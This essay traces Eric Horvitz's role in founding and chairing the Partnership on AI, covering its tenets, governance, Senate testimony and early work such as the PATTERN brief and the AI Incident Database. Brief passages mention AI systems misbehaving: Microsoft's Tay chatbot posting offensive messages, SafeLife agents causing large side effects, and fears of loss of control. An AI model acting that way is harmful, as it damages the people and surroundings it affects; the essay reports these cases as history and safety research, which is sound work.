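# Eric Horvitz and the founding of the Partnership on AI

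## Why did competing companies form the Partnership on AI in 2016?

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit organisation that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and society and recommends good practice in building and using it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. Eric Horvitz, then head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington, helped create the partnership and served as interim co-chair with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

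The founding companies were competing hard over AI at the time. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had rival voice assistants, and the day after the announcement Microsoft unveiled a new group of 5,000 people to develop AI technologies and products, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). Despite this competition, the companies set up a common body to look into the harms of their own technology.

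### AI in 2016

Much of the recent progress had come from deep learning, in which large networks of simple computing units learn to recognise patterns from examples. Within about five years it had greatly improved speech recognition and machine translation and had brought self-driving cars closer. In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go. Investment rose too. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) cited estimates from the research firm CB Insights that AI start-ups had received more than $7.5 billion since 2011, over $6 billion of it since 2014. Horvitz told Xconomy that the field had been at an "inflection point" for five to seven years, as data became plentiful, computers more powerful and algorithms more refined.

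Public attention to AI rose as well, and Horvitz had measured it. In September 2016, Fast and Horvitz (2016) published *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of New York Times coverage of AI since 1986. They searched more than three million articles, extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid online workers to rate each as optimistic or pessimistic and to mark particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that raised fears of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and worries about jobs and about machines without ethics had also grown.

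The numbers behind these trends are small, with loss of control coming up only 231 times in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if just one of three workers saw it. When they checked that rule on one fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted did not express the fear. They did find a similar rise in talk of losing control in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper.

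Some of the worry had concrete causes. In a piece carried by WGBH, an NPR reporter recalled Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it and was soon posting offensive messages. The reporter also mentioned a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a white tractor-trailer against a bright sky, killing the driver, and accusations of racism and sexism against Google's advertising algorithms. Individual companies had formed ethics boards and committees, but they had no common standards. Subbarao Kambhampati, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, told NPR that companies had sometimes had to "make up their own best practices". The reporter connected these failures with the new organisation. They are part of the background, but nothing the founders said at the launch shows that any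 one of them prompted the talks.

### From private talks to a public launch

Accounts differ on how long the companies had been talking. Guruduth Banavar, IBM's vice president of cognitive computing, told NPR that they had discussed the matter informally "for many years". According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), research scientists at the five companies had held several conversations over the past year or so, and the idea of a joint nonprofit came up only in 2016. In his launch statement, which GeekWire printed, Horvitz spoke of "early discussions among colleagues" that had grown into a long-term collaboration, which fits either account.

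The plan became public on 1 September 2016, four weeks before the companies were ready to announce it. Markoff (2016), in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the New York Times, relied largely on people who knew of the talks but were not authorised to discuss them. Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet had been meeting to discuss the effects of AI on jobs, transport and warfare. Markoff named Horvitz as one of the executives in the discussions. The group had no name or settled programme yet, but a memorandum circulating among the five companies included a tentative plan to announce the organisation in mid-September. DeepMind, which Alphabet owned, had asked to take part separately, and its place was still undecided.

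Someone the organisers had briefed told Markoff that their model was the Global Network Initiative. This coalition of technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics began work in October 2008, after two years of negotiation, to help companies resist government pressure to censor users or hand over personal data. Its launch statement, the Berkman Klein Center's *Diverse Coalition Launches New Effort To Respond to Government Censorship*, lists what member companies must do: assess the risks to human rights, ask governments for the legal grounds of their demands, train employees, and give whistle-blowers a way to report violations. Independent third parties assess whether the companies comply, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Google and Microsoft supported the initiative at its launch, and Facebook joined in May 2013, so three of the five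 companies already had first-hand experience of the arrangement.

Companies in the Global Network Initiative face pressure from governments, and they have an obvious reason to want allies against a censor. The comparison with AI is limited because many of AI's likely harms come from the companies' own products. A company has much less reason to welcome an outside assessor of those harms, and the announcement of 28 September made no provision for one.

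The launch took place at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson division. Horvitz represented Microsoft. The other representatives were Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning; Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research; and Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM. Conn (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute, listed two people from the Alphabet companies, Suleyman for DeepMind and the scientist Greg Corrado for Google. DeepMind was named separately in the announcement and held one of the two chairs. The Partnership on AI later explained that Google and DeepMind share one board seat, which rotates from year to year, so DeepMind did not get its own vote.

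Apple was missing from the first announcement. When reporters asked why, Horvitz replied that there had been discussions and that he would "personally hope to see them join", according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016). Apple joined on 27 January 2017, represented by Tom Gruber, who led development of its voice assistant Siri. The Partnership named Apple a founding member and explained that the company had been collaborating since before the first announcement. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) includes the Partnership's full statement.

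An Apple spokeswoman, Jenny Murphy, went further in TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*. She said Apple had contributed to the founding memorandum and to the tenets, the eight principles that the founding companies published at the launch, but had been unable to formalise its membership in time. This was Apple's own explanation for joining late. Statt's launch-day report, *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, said Apple had not yet decided whether to join, which sounds more like hesitation than slow paperwork. Apple was a secretive company, and had announced only in the months before it joined that its AI researchers could publish their work. The Partnership itself has been inconsistent about whether Apple was a founder. Its *About Us* page credits researchers from six companies, including Apple, with establishing the organisation,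 while its tenth-anniversary timeline names five founders and leaves Apple out.

### What the companies wanted

Technology companies had cooperated before when it benefited them. Markoff gave the example of their agreement in the 1990s on a standard method of encrypting online transactions, which helped make possible two decades of growth in internet business. It is harder to establish what each company expected to gain from the Partnership, since most of the evidence is statements that the founders prepared for the press.

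In his fullest explanation, an interview with Xconomy, Horvitz described research problems that all the companies shared. Developers were training systems on data with hidden biases, often without knowing it until somebody pointed to a bad decision. He wanted the Partnership to study, or pay outside researchers to study, how the whole industry could find and deal with such biases. Another problem was that AI systems, in Horvitz's view, were far worse at explaining their conclusions than at reaching them. If a hospital's system marks a patient as likely to be readmitted, for example, the doctor will want to know why. On self-driving cars, he said that people may never agree on a single ethics for what a car should do on a highway, but there could still be standards for how a car shows people the trade-offs built into it and whether they can change them.

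Horvitz's remarks about competition partly explain why the companies needed to act together. He told Xconomy that a company with slightly better algorithms "gets a lot more attention and eyeballs", which drives the whole industry to work faster. Research on the social and ethical effects had not kept up, and he called that part of the impetus for the Partnership. These remarks support a reasonable argument for a joint body, though Horvitz did not spell it out in this form. The market rewards speed and accuracy but offers little reward for explanation or checks on bias, so no company has much reason to go first, and a shared organisation spreads the cost. This argument fits what Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told Congress eighteen months after the launch. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018) traced the founding to leading technologists who saw a common need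 for best practices and dialogue. However, she was speaking for the organisation and had reason to describe its origin favourably.

The founders also openly wanted to promote AI. In their letter as founding co-chairs, Horvitz and Suleyman listed concerns about safety, fairness and jobs, then wrote that they had designed the Partnership partly to increase efforts to apply AI to problems in health, transport, education and science. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, argued that AI needed public engagement and ethical discussion, as well as good algorithms, to fulfil its potential. On this view, being open about the risks helps AI succeed, because a public that distrusts AI will not let it do much good.

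Public trust is the motive with the clearest evidence, because the companies stated it themselves. Herbrich said that the Partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society". LeCun said that researchers in industry took people's trust in them very seriously. Horvitz complained to reporters of an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI and, Statt reported, named it as one factor that had led him and his colleagues to act. Journalists saw a commercial motive. Parloff thought that the group aimed at least partly to defuse public concern, and Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, observed that rivals could all benefit from countering negative attitudes. Horvitz's complaint is somewhat at odds with his own study, which had found coverage to be mostly optimistic. He seems to have been concerned about the particular fears that were growing within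 that coverage.

In the introduction to their study, Fast and Horvitz also wrote that public concerns about AI "can translate into regulatory activity with potentially serious repercussions", and gave as an example calls for government to regulate AI as a threat to human existence. Markoff reported that one of the industry's main concerns was that regulators might write rules for its AI work. The day his article appeared, a Stanford University project that Horvitz funded published a report whose authors held that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", since AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one field to another. Peter Stone, one of those authors, added that they opposed only regulation done the wrong way. David Kenny, who managed IBM's Watson division, accepted a role for government but said that policies often lag behind technologies.

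At least in public, the companies' representatives objected to broad rules written by officials who did not understand the technology, not to all regulation. Horvitz told Xconomy that the Partnership's research might help show regulators the specific contexts in which regulation would be appropriate, and he told reporters at the launch that the group was open to working with public agencies. In their joint press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. This promise did little to limit their lobbying, since each company had its own lobbyists. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that asks for well-informed regulation wants better rules or only wants to delay them, but either aim would have been a reason to join.

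Markoff had written that the companies were trying to create a framework for a "self-policing organization", though nobody yet knew how it would work. But when journalists asked at the launch on 28 September whether the Partnership meant to govern the field, Horvitz, Suleyman and the other representatives said it was in no way a regulatory body. "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions," Suleyman said; the companies were there to learn from one another what was and wasn't working. The plan may have changed during September, or Markoff's sources may have used a stronger word than the companies would accept in public. The founders hoped the rest of the industry would follow their example. Statt noted that although the tenets opposed uses of AI that would violate human rights, it was unclear how the Partnership could stop a member from taking defence contracts or helping to build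 AI for the police.

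## What did Horvitz do to create and lead it?

In 2008, eight years before the companies announced the Partnership, Horvitz commissioned a panel of researchers to study the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a post he held from 2007 to 2009. The panel finished in February 2009 with a retreat at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The AI researchers chose Asilomar as a deliberate reference to that meeting, according to Horvitz's essay *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024).

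The panel had three groups, which studied the disruptions AI might cause in the short term, the pace of longer-term progress and how to keep AI under control, and the ethical and legal questions. Horvitz later summarised their findings in his slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2016). The researchers thought that machine learning might improve suddenly and that criminals would find uses for AI. They disagreed about how worrying superintelligence was, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but they saw a need for research on how to specify what a system should do, make it robust and control its behaviour. Machine learning did improve suddenly, but this had already happened when Horvitz wrote the slides, and he may have given the warning more prominence than the panel did.

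The panel also concluded that the exercise was worth repeating, which led in 2014 to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. Horvitz funded the project, whose first report opposed regulating AI in general. Its endowment is supposed to last as long as the university does. A standing committee oversees the work, and a new panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years. Horvitz was one of the committee's seven members and wrote a memo that proposed 18 topics, including warfare, criminal uses of AI and loss of control of AI systems.

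The first panel had 17 members, 13 of them from universities. In its report on life in a typical North American city in 2030, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", but said that too little money was going into research on AI's effects on society and that private as well as public funds should support it. Four weeks later, the founding companies pledged several years of funding to the Partnership, which would work on those effects. Horvitz was involved in both the report and the Partnership, and their aims overlapped, but the report can't have prompted the Partnership because the companies had already been talking for months.

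Horvitz wanted another organisation even though the Stanford study had barely begun. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that AI now affected so much of life that periodic studies by experts were not enough. He argued that people from many backgrounds had to help guide it, and that scientists had a duty "to establish venues for listening and responding". The Partnership would keep companies, academics and civil-society groups, such as civil-liberties organisations, in continuing discussion, whereas an expert panel disbands after writing its report. Horvitz said that as the Partnership's chair he had seen the value of bringing scientists together with policymakers and civil-liberties experts.

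That explanation came eight years after the launch. In 2016, the computer scientist Greg Hager instead stressed the connection between industry and university research. In *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, he pointed out that industry supplied only about 10% of funding for academic computing research, a share that had hardly moved in over a decade while technology companies became some of the most valuable in the world. He hoped the Partnership would bring universities new money and a clearer agenda. The only precedent he could think of in any industry was the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium that pools money for research on computer chips. Hager had served on the first Stanford panel and Horvitz contributed to his article, so Hager was not a detached observer.

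### Drafting the tenets

Horvitz took part in the private talks and served as interim co-chair. The most detailed evidence of what else he did in 2016 is his account of how the tenets were drafted, which he gave to Xconomy in the week of the launch.

The text went back and forth between the companies. Horvitz said he had felt "extremely empowered to make decisions" for Microsoft, which he loved and trusted to support him. But he noticed signs that other companies were reviewing the text at different levels, and sensed that "some legal review" was going on about what the words might mean for business. He didn't think anybody felt the final wording involved any compromise.

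Horvitz's account is good evidence that he worked on the tenets himself and could agree wording for Microsoft without constantly consulting his superiors, but it is weaker evidence about the other companies. He inferred the legal review from what came back to him, and he could only guess whether his counterparts felt they had given something up. He was also promoting a new organisation to a reporter, so he would have had little reason to dwell on disagreements. He did not specify which tenets he wrote or what, if anything, the lawyers changed.

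The other founders' public statements offer little to check this account against, because none describes how the companies agreed on the text of the tenets. Suleyman wrote at the launch that DeepMind was proud to have worked with the other companies, then turned to the Partnership's aims. LeCun talked about public trust. In a 2020 profile of Rossi, IBM credited her with having "spearheaded" its efforts as a founding member, which suggests that she did for IBM some of what Horvitz did for Microsoft. In the Partnership on AI's *Partnering for Impact* (2025), Rossi recalled a community that felt like "an AI ethics family". Apple claimed that it had also contributed to the tenets but gave no details.

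### Two roles at the Senate

Two months after the launch, on 30 November 2016, Horvitz appeared before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) listed him first as interim co-chair of the Partnership and second as head of Microsoft's lab. But in his written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Horvitz said that he was speaking "in my role at Microsoft". He mentioned the Partnership only in the opening paragraph, where he noted that he was its co-chair.

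The distinction was sensible because the Partnership did not yet have a full board that could agree on a position, and its founding companies had said it did not intend to lobby. But much of the testimony overlapped with the Partnership's agenda, particularly on safety.

Horvitz expected companies and governments to increasingly use AI where mistakes could do serious harm, as in cars, surgery, air transport and weapons. He described several ways such systems could fail. An attacker might interfere with a component. A system might meet a situation its designers had not modelled, because the world outside the laboratory is full of what he called "unknown unknowns". He also mentioned the fear that a system might alter its own workings, and treated it as a research subject like the others.

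Some of the remedies he proposed came from older branches of engineering. Verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program will stay within set limits, either by analysing it in advance or by monitoring it as it runs. Control theory, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft stable, could be extended to allow for faulty sensors and for what a system learns about its surroundings. Its methods could then keep the chance of failure below a chosen level, provided that the assumptions about the world were correct. Horvitz worried most about situations that designers fail to anticipate, where those assumptions may be wrong, so he also wanted research on systems that can cope with gaps in their own models.

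He separately discussed machines that share control with people. A car that hands the wheel back to its driver, for example, has to make sure the driver understands what is happening. Horvitz suggested that developers share best practices for how systems signal to people in such settings, and said they might also need best practices for testing new systems and reporting the results. On fairness, he warned that data used to advise judges on bail could contain and amplify old biases.

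He mostly recommended that government provide support through research funding, access to public data and training for workers. He wanted government, industry and civil society to work out guidelines together, and thought formal industry standards might make sense later if they did "not impede innovation". He did not ask for new legal limits on dangerous uses of AI. This was Microsoft's position, but it left a large role for an organisation like the Partnership, and a senator who had read the witness list could easily have taken it for the Partnership's view as well.

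Horvitz returned to these subjects in July 2017, writing that researchers needed to talk through their differences over superintelligence and that experts in verification, security and fail-safe design should help. This time he mentioned the Partnership, in a list of promising efforts that began with his 2008 panel and the Stanford study. He described its job as recommending best practices for developing and using AI, and did not suggest that it would itself solve the technical problems of safety.

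### From interim co-chair to former director

On 27 January 2017 the Partnership announced its first full board, which added Apple's Tom Gruber and six other people (Campus Technology, *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*, 2017). Horvitz's term as interim co-chair may have ended then, but the Partnership's later announcements do not give a date. The Partnership later called him its founding chair, and Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a charity, its founding vice chair. Two company executives had shared the top post at the launch, but the lasting arrangement had a company scientist as chair and someone from a nonprofit as vice chair.

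The chair did not run the organisation from day to day. Under the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, directors approve its overall research plan and strategy, and the board decides on every application to become a Partner, but directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. If the board followed these rules throughout his tenure, Horvitz could influence the Partnership's direction and choice of leaders, but its staff and Partners are mainly responsible for any particular report.

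The Partnership still had no executive director in May 2017, after a board retreat, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. Terah Lyons took the job later that year and left on 31 January 2021. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, Lyons recalled that when she arrived the Partnership "was still an idea full of promise", and Horvitz credited her with taking it "into the air". Both letters suggest that Lyons and her staff did more than the founders to turn the plan into a working organisation, though farewell letters are usually generous.

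Horvitz announced in the same statement that Rebecca Finlay would take over as acting executive director. She had been vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and had sat on the Partnership's board since early 2020. The board then searched internationally for a permanent head and unanimously chose Finlay, as Horvitz told Partners in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*. He praised her for leading work on a new strategic plan and for her good relations with the board, staff and Partners.

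Three people who later served as chair or vice-chair also joined the board while Horvitz was chair: Jatin Aythora of the BBC, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Joelle Pineau of Meta. He welcomed them in the Partnership on AI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity*. The next generation of leaders therefore came largely from the board he chaired, though his welcome isn't evidence that he recruited them.

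Horvitz's term as chair ended on 4 October 2023, seven years after the launch, and Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research, succeeded him. Horvitz became chair emeritus, an honorary title, and remained a full director for a time (Partnership on AI, 2023). He left the board in 2024, when the Partnership on AI said that his term had concluded and named six new directors, including Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

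Horvitz still has an honorary connection to the Partnership. In 2024, he was one of four people to receive its first ChangeMaker awards, and its *ChangeMakers* page lists him, LeCun, Rossi and Herbrich in a group of supporters who meet to discuss AI. The title of chair emeritus passed to Holland in 2026, when the Partnership made Aythora its chair.

### Who founded the Partnership?

The announcements of September 2016 and the Partnership's tenth-anniversary timeline credit companies with founding it. But Horvitz wrote in a 2024 essay that "AI scientists from industry, academia, and non-profit research centers" co-founded the Partnership in 2016. The organisation's governance page similarly attributes the founding to representatives of technology companies, civil society and academic institutions.

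The difference matters because a body founded by scientists from many places sounds more independent than one founded by five large companies. As of September 2016, the companies have the better claim to being the founders. They provided the money, and everyone presented as a founding member at the launch worked for them. According to the press release, as Conn quoted it, academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics "will be invited to join the Board", so they did not yet have a formal part in governing the organisation.

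The broader version makes more sense if the founding includes the creation of the full board in January 2017. Horvitz seems to have seen it that way early on, since he wrote in July 2017 that people from industry, academia and civil society had formed the Partnership "earlier this year", which fits the date of the board but not the launch. His 2024 essay kept the broad list of founders but moved the date back to 2016, which gives outsiders a larger role at the start than the launch documents support. Academics may have advised the companies privately before the September 2016 launch, but the public accounts of the talks describe researchers and executives from the companies.

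Calling the founders "AI scientists" is fairer, since Horvitz, LeCun and Rossi were all researchers. Xconomy said the tenets were drafted by like-minded people, often with academic backgrounds, at competing companies. Still, they could commit their employers only with their employers' permission. Horvitz's remark about making decisions for Microsoft shows how closely the scientist's role and the company's were connected.

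It is unclear who first proposed the Partnership. Horvitz has not claimed the idea in his main public accounts of it. In the 2024 essay he wrote that he "commissioned" the 2008 panel, but he credited the Partnership to scientists as a group and claimed only the title of founding chair. He may have been modest, or the idea may have had no single author. His 2016 remark about "early discussions among colleagues", whom he didn't name, fits either explanation.

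## What did it promise on safety and society, and what did its early work produce?

The founding companies jointly published eight tenets and a set of goals for the Partnership. Most of the tenets describe intentions. In the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, the members promise to "seek to ensure" that AI benefits as many people as possible, to educate and listen to the public, and to support open research on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal effects. They believe that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of people and that systems should be understandable. They also want to hear from businesses in the fields that use AI and to build trust among AI scientists and engineers.

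The sixth tenet is the longest and comes closest to setting limits. It covers privacy, respect for everyone AI may affect, socially responsible research, and robust, reliable technology. Its last clause commits members to opposing AI that would "violate international conventions or human rights" and to promoting "safeguards and technologies that do no harm". Xconomy noticed echoes of the Hippocratic Oath and of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots.

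The human-rights clause has some content, because governments have written the conventions down and courts interpret them. But the companies did not specify who would decide whether a product violated a convention or, as Statt had noted, how the clause would be enforced. "Do no harm" is even harder to apply. A self-driving car that killed far fewer people than human drivers do would still kill some, and the tenet is no help in deciding whether that is acceptable.

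McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) quoted the launch press release, in which the companies promised to give corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. Outsiders could check that promise, and the companies kept it with the full board of January 2017. The Partnership on AI also set four goals: to develop best practices, improve public understanding, provide a place for open discussion, and encourage ambitious uses of AI for social good. As part of this work, it promised to pay for "objective third-party studies" of ethics, safety and fairness.

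In May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced more specific plans. It would set up working groups to develop best practices, a fellowship for people at nonprofits, a best-paper award across several conferences, and a series of "AI Grand Challenges". It did set up the working groups. The other three projects do not appear in its tenth-anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*. Because the timeline is meant to celebrate achievements, their absence suggests, but does not prove, that they produced little.

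### What "safety" meant

The Partnership divided its subject into six areas. The first, Safety-Critical AI, covered fields such as healthcare and transport, where a system's mistake can injure or kill. Where AI supplemented or replaced human decisions, the founders wanted it to be safe, trustworthy and "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people it affected. A separate area covered fairness, transparency and accountability, including the hidden biases and unexplained conclusions that Horvitz had described at the launch. Together, these areas mainly concerned whether systems already in use, or close to it, worked reliably, treated people fairly and produced results that could be explained.

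The working group on safety took a slightly longer view. In its charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, the group asked who gets to define safety, how developers should choose the values and limits they build into a system, and how to measure success. It planned to study attacks on machine-learning systems, ways to measure how predictable a system is, and how human behaviour contributes to accidents. It also recognised a "pressing longer-term question" about the foundations that more capable AI would need.

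Loss of control over advanced AI could fit under that heading, but the charter does not name it. The closest term in the Partnership's goals is "containment", which AI researchers use for keeping a system within limits it cannot escape. It appears unexplained in a long list that also includes reliability and robustness.

Some of the Partnership's members worried about losing control of AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, whose director Nick Bostrom had written a well-known book on the dangers of superintelligence, joined in May 2017. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which both work on the long-term risks of AI, joined that October. Horvitz had included loss of control among the topics he proposed for the Stanford study. Near-term problems may have been easier for such a mixed membership to agree on. The founders also had a reason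 to avoid discussing loss of control, since they wanted to calm public fears of AI, but no public document shows that this shaped the charter.

### From Berlin to the first publications

The Partners first met as a group in Berlin in the week of 23 October 2017, according to Santa Clara University's *Center Joins Partnership on AI*. The Partnership had 53 Partners by then. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* described the meeting as an inaugural workshop to choose research themes, so the Partnership was still deciding what to study a year after its launch.

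Three working groups began in the first half of 2018, covering jobs and the economy, fairness and transparency, and safety. When Lyons testified to Congress that April, more than 120 people from partner organizations were contributing to the groups, but she had no finished study to report. The safety group was the last to meet, in May, at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco. Its chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft, according to the Partnership on AI's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco*. The groups had grown to more than 150 people by August, when they published their charters (the Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*).

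The Partnership's first substantial publications came in 2019, more than two years after the launch. They included a report on the risk-assessment tools that American courts and prisons use, and a framework for thinking about how people and AI systems work together. In December the Partnership released SafeLife, a simulated world for testing whether AI agents can do a task without needless damage to their surroundings. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reported that the first agents its developers trained did the task well but caused large side effects. Other researchers soon used SafeLife to test a method of preventing such effects, which *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes.

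It is hard to tell what these publications achieved, because a company can cite a recommendation without changing anything, or adopt it without making its products any safer. The Partnership's timeline lists citations by government agencies and reports that companies adopted its advice, but it includes no measurements of what changed for the people affected. Outside evidence shows how much three of the best-known outputs from 2020 and 2021 achieved.

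### The argument against PATTERN

On 26 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US attorney general, William Barr, told the Federal Bureau of Prisons how to choose inmates for transfer to home confinement. One factor was their score on PATTERN, an algorithm that estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to be arrested again. Inmates who scored above "minimum", the lowest risk level, would not get priority, which could affect whether they survived as the virus spread through prisons.

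Five weeks later, the Partnership published *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, a brief by Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova (2020) against this use of the tool. They found that the tool's designers had not built it to do what Barr now wanted.

PATTERN's general score measures the risk of any new arrest, and most such arrests are for low-level crimes. An inmate could therefore score "minimum" for violence and still lose priority because of the general score. Arrest records also reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so a tool built on them can reproduce racial bias. An earlier version had rated 7% of Black men as minimum risk, against 30% of white men, according to the Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*. Nobody had tested the tool on people sent home early in their sentences, let alone during a pandemic. It gave heavy weight to age and criminal history but did not account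 for illness, so a young inmate with lung disease and a record of minor offences would not get priority.

Fogliato and colleagues concluded that officials should not put these scores ahead of the health of vulnerable prisoners. They left open whether PATTERN might be useful for its original purpose of guiding programmes that help inmates avoid reoffending. The brief drew on the Partnership's 2019 report, which set ten minimum requirements for such tools and found that no existing tool met them all.

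This was a clear argument on an urgent question, but a coalition of civil-rights groups had already made a stronger one. The coalition wrote to the government on 3 April, rejecting the use of PATTERN "or any other recidivism risk assessment tool" to keep vulnerable people in prison. Upturn (2020), a nonprofit that was itself a Partner, published the letter. The Partnership's brief came almost four weeks later and made a narrower objection. It carried a notice that it did not reflect the views of any particular member, and it criticized a government tool, so no Partner had to change a product.

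There is no good evidence that the brief changed policy, and the Partnership's later account does not mention any change. In January 2022, WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) showed that the tool was still used in decisions about early release. The tool also underestimated the risk that some inmates of colour would return to violent crime, so not all of its errors overstated risk. By May the Justice Department was reviewing it for racial bias, according to The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022). The Partnership may not have prompted that review, because the department had many other critics. Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union told WUNC that civil-rights groups had warned Congress and the department about such tools "from the beginning".

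### The AI Incident Database

The Partnership's most widely used early product is a searchable collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and it makes almost no recommendations. McGregor, who represented the XPRIZE Foundation, one of the Partners, described it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). He complained that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because nobody kept a common record of them. A few individuals had made lists, but these were incomplete and hard to search.

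McGregor's main model was aviation. Airlines and regulators record both accidents and incidents that made an accident much more likely, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. He partly credited this shared record for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He also borrowed from computer security, where every publicly known software flaw gets a number that anyone can cite.

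The database works in a similar way. People submit published reports, mostly from the press, and editors group those about the same event under a single number. Incident 3, for example, combined 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A company about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and learn that police arrested a man after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The company would then know to label its machine translations clearly.

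McGregor acknowledged that the Partnership had built a catalogue instead of a set of rules because its mix of companies and civil-society groups made it hard to agree on what anyone ought to do. In 2018 one of its working groups considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but dropped the idea because some members doubted that anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. The database avoided such disputes by collecting reports from every side and letting different groups add their own classifications. Incidents had no titles at first, since companies and nonprofits would have struggled to agree on them.

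The database opened in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports and moved to its own independent nonprofit in 2022. By 2024 it had over 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, according to its editors in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). These reports cover far fewer incidents. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used all 874 incidents in the database on 13 January 2025 to check whether the failures that software developers worry about match the ones that happen.

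Other researchers have used the database too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after AI causes harm, counts it as one of the two most prominent of its kind. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which proposes software to match new reports with known incidents, describes its growing use in research and governance. There is less evidence that people outside the Partnership adopted most of its other early work.

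However, McGregor's main intended users were product managers, risk officers and engineers. Accounting and law firms asked to collaborate before the launch, but there is little public evidence that companies now check the database before they release a product, and nobody has shown that it prevents accidents. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because the aviation record contains flight data and the findings of expert investigators, whereas the AI database depends largely on what journalists discover. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore mean more harm or just more coverage.

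### Norms for publishing research

In May 2021 the Partnership took up the problem of AI research that others might misuse. Biologists and computer-security experts had long-established customs for publishing dangerous findings, but AI had advanced too quickly for its researchers to develop them. Some had already drawn heavy criticism, including for trying to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces.

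The Partnership spent two years on workshops and consultations, including public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its staff also studied how other fields had handled hard cases, such as the dispute over publishing research on the H5N1 bird-flu virus. They found no consensus. Some AI researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

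The resulting white paper, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), has six recommendations for three groups:

- Individual researchers should disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences.
- Research leaders should review possible harms earlier, and commend people who point them out.
- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review, and set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

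The first of these is the most specific. Researchers should explain what their work contributes and why they did it, consider its possible consequences, and report how much computing power it used. Someone who develops a way to manipulate video, for example, could describe its legitimate use in film, the danger of fake pornography, and any tools that would detect the fakes. The white paper also acknowledges that weak reviews could give people a false sense of security and that strict ones could discourage open science.

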